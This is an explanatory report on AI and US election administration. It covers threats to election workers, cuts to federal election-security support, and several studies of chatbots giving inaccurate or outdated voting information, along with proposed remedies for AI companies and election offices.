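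The Justice Department set up an Election Threats Task Force in 2021 to prosecute threats against people who run elections. In *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Delivers Remarks*, the department's text from a May 2024 task force meeting, Garland described five cases. In one, a Texas man was sentenced to three and a half years for threatening Arizona officials and their children and calling for a mass shooting of poll workers. Garland did not mention AI.

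According to Axios' *DOJ* (2024), Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said at the same briefing that people threatening election workers were using new technologies to "mask their identities and communicate their threats," and called AI the most disruptive of these technologies. Prosecutors would seek longer sentences when someone used AI to make a threat more dangerous. A department spokesperson said existing sentencing rules already allow this, for example when a defendant used sophisticated means. By then the task force had brought 17 prosecutions and won 13 convictions.

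Monaco repeated the warning that August. According to the department's text of her speech, *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks* (Monaco, 2024), she said that AI could embolden people who threaten election workers and help them hide. The department had prosecuted nearly 700 threats cases in two years, about 400 of them involving threats to public officials, including judges, police and election workers. Monaco did not describe a case in which someone had used AI to threaten an election worker. The warning is plausible, since AI can clone a voice or write many variations of an abusive message, but these speeches don't show how often this happens.

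Much of the harassment requires little technology. Romero (2024), in *Election officials continue to face threats, harassment ahead of November*, reported that a masked man filmed workers at the election office in King County, Washington, and posted some of their names and contact details online. Dozens of calls and emails followed. The same office had received two letters containing fentanyl in 2023. Offices responded by changing how they open mail and stocking Narcan, which reverses opioid overdoses. The clerk of Adams County, Colorado, has worn a bulletproof vest to work every day since the 2020 election.

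AI might make personal details easier to find and use, so the Brennan Center advised offices to remove unnecessary ones, such as the names of employees' relatives, from their websites. This takes little effort and also makes phishing harder, though it can't remove details available elsewhere.

The best recent figures come from the Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* (2026). The center invited 8,760 local officials to take part online between January 27 and February 26, and 834 responded. It weighted the answers by region and jurisdiction size and gave a margin of error of 3 percentage points. But fewer than one in ten responded, and weighting can't fully correct the results if officials with stronger worries were more willing to answer.

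The Brennan Center's *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (2026) reports that 32 percent of the officials surveyed had experienced threats, harassment or abuse because of their job, down from 38 percent in 2025. Fourteen percent had been threatened, and 65 percent of this group had received a threat in person. These results don't fit well with AI having already caused a surge in threats. They don't rule out a smaller effect, and the share reporting abuse may have fallen partly because officials who suffered the worst of it have left. In the center's 2024 survey, more than a third of officials knew someone who had resigned at least partly over safety.

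### Money, federal support and training

In 2026, 63 percent of officials were still concerned that AI would make their job more difficult or dangerous. The question combined difficulty with danger, so we can't tell how many were thinking of threats and how many of extra work. Eighty percent said their annual budget needed to grow over the next five years to keep up with election administration and security, and more than one in five had had a budget request denied.

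CISA now gives election offices much less help. It halted its election security work in March 2025, according to Shorman's *Local election officials worry about federal cuts to security, survey shows*. Its services had included briefings on foreign interference and physical security assessments of election offices, which matter to clerks worried about threats as well as hacking. The Trump administration also cut funding for the Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a network that officials and vendors used to warn each other about risks, the Brennan Center (2026) noted in an April statement.

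In the center's 2025 survey of 858 local officials, 80 percent said CISA should provide at least as much support as in 2024, according to Axios' *Local election officials start looking to states after Trump cuts* (2025). StateScoop reported that 87 percent thought it important for state and local governments to fill the gaps left by the federal cuts. A year later, 75 percent said their state or local government had provided no additional resources to fill them.

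Officials have tried to make up for some of this by working with other agencies. Eighty-nine percent planned to coordinate with at least one other state or local agency for the 2026 midterms. Eighty percent planned to work with law enforcement, but only 54 percent planned to work with a state or local IT agency, which is a weak point if attacks increasingly come through software.

Training costs less than additional staff, and demand for it is high. Eighty-six percent of officials said government election security training would be beneficial, and 83 percent said the same of guidance on emerging threats. Forty-six percent wanted government guidance on using AI in election administration, up from 31 percent in 2024. Officials have practical reasons to want this guidance, since 16 percent already used AI at work, twice the share in 2025, and 19 percent had heard from companies selling AI products.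 Those who used AI did so mostly for routine jobs such as drafting social media posts. King County's elections director told Romero that AI had saved at least $100,000 that could go toward translation services.

Arizona State University has started to provide some of this help through its AI + Elections Lab, which the Brennan Center says is in line with its recommendations. The lab's AI + Elections Clinic has an advisory council that includes TJ Pyche of the Elections Group, the consultancy that also worked on Arizona's 2023 tabletop exercise. In *Learning Curve*, Pyche, Praetz and Bill Gates, who runs the university's Mechanics of Democracy Laboratory, announced a monthly newsletter and webinars for election officials, and offered to speak to individual offices and state associations. Gates told Declare News that small counties could use the help most. Many of those counties would have to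 spare their only election worker to attend.

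## Chatbots that give wrong voting information

A voter who can't get through to an overstretched election office may ask a chatbot instead. By July 2026, election officials were dealing with voters who used ChatGPT or Claude to look up election dates, according to ABC News' *Should you ask AI about voting?* (2026). Many more people get AI answers without opening a chatbot. *AI and Elections* (2026), a test by the nonprofit States United, cites a Pew Research Center finding that 60 percent of US adults read the AI summaries above their search results.

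Wrong answers are a problem for the election office as well as the voter, because officials have to correct errors in a system they can't edit. They can see a false post on social media, but a chatbot's answer appears on one person's screen. The office may not learn of the error until someone turns up at the wrong polling place, and may never learn of it if the voter stays home. When the error concerns a deadline, staff may have only days to notice it, reach the company and warn the public. Vandewalker's 2020 advice relied on voters looking to the election office for accurate information, but someone who already has an answer that sounds certain has less reason to check with the office.

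### How a fluent answer goes wrong

Nevada has let people register and vote on the same day since 2019. In January 2024, testers asked five AI models how to register there, and all five gave inaccurate answers, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024). Claude, Gemini, GPT-4 and Mixtral left out same-day registration and gave a registration deadline weeks before the election. Llama 2 mentioned the option but told voters to bring proof of residency, when a driver's license or other ID is enough.

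If an unregistered voter in Reno had put that question to one of the first four models a week before Election Day, the answer would have listed several plausible steps and a registration deadline that had already passed. It would not have included advice to call the county and ask about another way to register. Francisco Aguilar, Nevada's secretary of state, took part in the test and said that anyone using a chatbot so late "would have never voted." Some people would surely have heard from another source about same-day registration, but those who trusted the answer would have stayed home.

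The length of the answers made them more convincing. Each listed four to six steps, and across the test the inaccurate answers were longer on average than the accurate ones. GPT-4's answer also included a requirement that people convicted of felonies have their civil rights restored, although Nevada does this automatically when they leave prison.

Voting rules differ between states and change between elections, while old pages stay online. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models in June 2026 how long Arizona voters have to fix a mismatched signature on a mail ballot. Every model except Gemini gave the old deadline of five business days after Election Day in at least one answer, but the limit for 2026 was five calendar days. The real deadline was therefore Sunday, November 8, two days earlier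 than the Tuesday, November 10 deadline under the old rule.

Other answers are accurate but incomplete. Utah asks mail voters for a four-digit identification number, but officials can still count a ballot without it if the signature matches. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of the 36 answers to their three broader questions about voting by mail, 9 mentioned the number, and only 4 of those explained what happens without it. Voters who don't know the rule exists are unlikely to ask the narrow question that gets the full answer.

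Some models also answered without citing any source, probably because they had not searched the web. Only a third of those answers were complete.

### The 2024 tests and the Grok error

The Nevada question came from a workshop at Columbia University, where more than 40 election officials and AI experts put 26 questions to the five models. Small teams voted on each of the 130 answers, and majorities rated 51 percent inaccurate, 40 percent harmful and 38 percent incomplete. Llama 2 answered that Californians could vote by text message, which no state allows. Gemini wrongly answered that there was no voting precinct in the zip code of a mostly Black neighborhood in Philadelphia.

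Proof News acknowledged that the sample was small and not necessarily representative. The organizers also used the companies' developer interfaces rather than the public chatbots, and a Meta spokesperson called the analysis "meaningless" for that reason. The objection is fair when judging what Meta's own users saw, but it matters less for the many apps and websites that outside developers build on the same models, often without the safeguards in the companies' own products.

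Later that year, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) gave five chatbots 77 prompts about voting with a disability and found 61 percent of the answers deficient in some way. Voters with disabilities often depend on special arrangements that differ from place to place, so a general answer is more likely to fail them.

After President Biden withdrew from the race that summer, Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, falsely told users that Kamala Harris could not replace him at the top of the Democratic ticket. Tisler and Clapman (2024) wrote in *The Briefing* that whether states still had time to list a new nominee "wasn't a hard question." According to the Brennan Center, Grok repeated the claim for more than a week. Election officials from the affected states publicly urged X to change the chatbot and pointed out that other companies sent users with certain election questions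 to nonpartisan sites such as CanIVote.org.

### What had improved by 2026

The best evidence of progress comes from States United, which tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries twice. In September and October 2025, 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9 percent of Google's contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, it found no errors in 402 responses.

The improvement was somewhat smaller than the drop to zero suggests. The first round covered three basic questions in six states, and the second covered a wider set of questions in three of those states. Partway through the second round, Google also began replacing its written summaries for election questions with lists of links, which state no deadlines that could be wrong.

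Accurate answers also left out information. ChatGPT omitted at least one declared candidate from 88.9 percent of its lists for governor's races, mostly because new candidates were still entering. It mentioned a state election website in only 39.4 percent of its responses, but did so 88.2 percent of the time when asked where to find the closest polling place. States United explains that a chatbot without the voter's address can do little except point to the official lookup tool. Companies could also have chatbots refer voters to official sites for registration and mail voting, since a chatbot can answer those questions but may not have the latest rule.

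When De la Fuente and colleagues asked harder questions, the results were worse, with 29 percent of English answers incomplete, outdated or wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89 percent of its answers accurate and complete, while Meta's Muse Spark scored 61 percent and twice gave Election Day as November 4 instead of November 3. Across all six models, 55 percent of Spanish answers were accurate and complete, compared with 71 percent of English answers. Most of that gap came from missing details, such as a deadline or the option of a provisional ballot, rather than false statements.

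Errors continued until the midterms. On November 2, the day before the election, NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) had commissioned (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). In October, 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 percent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

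The Brennan Center's August 2026 brief, *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?*, tested how chatbots respond to election conspiracy theories. Norden, a co-author, told Hendrix that the researchers posed as people sympathetic to the theories, used claims they had found on X and elsewhere, and kept challenging the replies. Every chatbot disputed every theory, but half of all responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and one in three had a factual error. Many of the broken links led to federal pages that the Trump administration had taken down.

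Chatbots were already better at answering questions about famous falsehoods in 2024, when the only workshop question that all five models answered accurately was whether the 2020 election was stolen. Journalists and officials have debunked that claim thousands of times, whereas few pages explain that Arizona changed a signature deadline. Accurate answers about famous falsehoods are therefore weak evidence that a chatbot will give the correct date for the end of a particular county's early voting.

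### Why the percentages don't line up

Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported on a Forum AI test in which nearly 36 percent of answers to news questions about elections had at least one factual error. The 2026 failure rates range from zero to about half, largely because the researchers asked different questions and counted different failures.

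| Test | Questions | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, January–February | Common voter questions in three states | A verifiable factual error | 0% |
| Forum AI, reported by Bloomberg Government in May | News questions about elections | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, June | Voter questions in ten states, in English | Incomplete, outdated or wrong | 29% |
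| Brennan Center, described to Hendrix in August | Conspiracy theories, with repeated challenges | A factual inaccuracy or bad citation | Half |
| IFPG, reported by Bot Mutiny, October | Voting logistics | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |

The failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. If de la Fuente and colleagues had counted only outdated and false answers, their rate would have been 12 percent instead of 29. The two tests used different chatbots and questions, so the 12 percent is not directly comparable to the October figure, though the two are close. The ten states were also unusually difficult, because the researchers chose them partly for recent rule changes and lawsuits. They asked each question only once per model and language, and a model can answer the same question differently the next time.

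For the same reasons, the fall from 51 percent in 2024 to 13.9 percent in October 2026 isn't a measured trend. Chatbots have probably improved a lot on basic questions, but nobody has repeated the 2024 workshop with the same questions and scoring. None of these tests measured how many people acted on a wrong answer.

### Sending voters to official sites

The quickest remedy is for AI companies to send people with voting questions to an official or nonpartisan source. A fixed banner outside the generated text works even when the chatbot's answer is wrong. Anthropic shows one in Claude that links to TurboVote, a service run by the nonprofit Democracy Works, and States United recommends that other companies do something similar.

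The companies have a mixed record on their promises. In January 2024, OpenAI pledged to direct people seeking election information to CanIVote.org, but Proof News found no mention of the site in any of GPT-4's answers that month. The test didn't use the public version of ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI broke the pledge there. Anthropic introduced its redirect after the workshop and acknowledged that the redirect did not appear in products other developers built on Claude.

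Bernard (2026) reports in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that, for 2026, OpenAI arranged to use voting information from Democracy Works and Google promised direct links to official resources. As of June, Bernard found no equivalent plan for Meta's chatbot, no updated one from Microsoft and no clear election policy at xAI, which makes Grok. Perplexity's 2024 election hub was inactive. AI companies signed an accord in Munich before the 2024 election, but Norden told Hendrix that its website seemed to have disappeared and that there had been no recent reporting on progress.

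These plans mostly concern where information comes from, and none that Bernard describes sets a target for accuracy. A company can therefore keep its promise and still mislead voters. Anthropic provided the banner it had promised, yet Claude had the highest error rate reported from the October test. Google's lists contained links but no guidance on which one to trust. A banner is useful, but the company still has to fix the chatbot's wrong answers.

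### Making official pages easier to use

Election offices can improve the information chatbots find. De la Fuente and colleagues collected chatbots' answers to ordinary voter questions and found that 60 percent of the citations were to government sites. They advise offices to remove outdated pages and PDFs, archive material from past elections and make sure search software can read the current rules. States United also recommends plain language, consistent web addresses and structured data, which means labels in a page's code that let software identify deadlines and addresses.

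Better pages should help most where all the chatbots make the same mistake. In Arizona, even the best model got no more than 70 percent of its answers fully right, which suggests that up-to-date information was hard to find. In Ohio, the models ranged from 30 to 83 percent. Better pages would help less there because at least one model could already find and interpret most of the rules. Citing more official pages doesn't guarantee better answers either. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were the two most accurate models, but government sources made up 95 percent of GPT-5.5's citations and 38 percent of Gemini's.

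States should do most of this work, because they set many of the rules and small counties rarely have web staff to spare. A state can publish one page on registration and mail voting, in English and Spanish and marked with its publication date, for every county to link to. Counties would still have to keep information about polling places and opening hours current.

### Reporting and correcting errors

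A chatbot may keep repeating an old voting rule even if election offices publish good web pages. De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that officials regularly ask chatbots the questions voters ask, record the errors and report them to the companies. This takes little technical skill, and a state office or association could do it for all officials. But it only works if someone at the company reads the report and can act on it before the relevant voting deadline.

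There is little sign of such a channel. According to Campaigns & Elections' *OpenAI Outlines Election Safeguards Ahead of Midterms*, OpenAI planned to brief the national associations of secretaries of state and state election directors, but the topic was cybersecurity. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Lawler (2026), Representatives Michael Lawler and Josh Gottheimer asked seven companies how quickly they correct factual errors that candidates, campaigns and elected officials report about themselves. Even from a full reply, a county clerk would not learn whom to contact about a wrong registration deadline. Norden said that no AI company had consulted the Brennan Center before it published its brief, though those it contacted afterward were receptive.

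Companies should name a contact for election offices and commit to a response time, which should be shorter in the weeks before an election. An office that reports an error should send the official page or legal text that shows the answer is wrong. The company then needs to ask the chatbot the question again in several wordings, and in Spanish, because a model that gets the rule right once may get it wrong in a broader answer.

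Meanwhile, officials can correct the error in public. This suited the Grok case because many users had received the same false claim and officials from several states could respond together. Public correction is harder when answers differ from person to person. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes work by MIT researchers who are finding such differences. A public correction may also introduce the wrong answer to people who never saw it.

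A general warning avoids that problem. In October 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, told voters not to rely on chatbots for election information because they can get poll sites, deadlines and voting requirements wrong (*New York warns voters to verify AI-generated election claims before sharing*, 2026). To correct a specific error, the office can publish the correct rule prominently and ask local news outlets to repeat it. The correction may also reach later chatbot answers, since news coverage made up 15 percent of the links in the second States United test, but the researchers did not test this.
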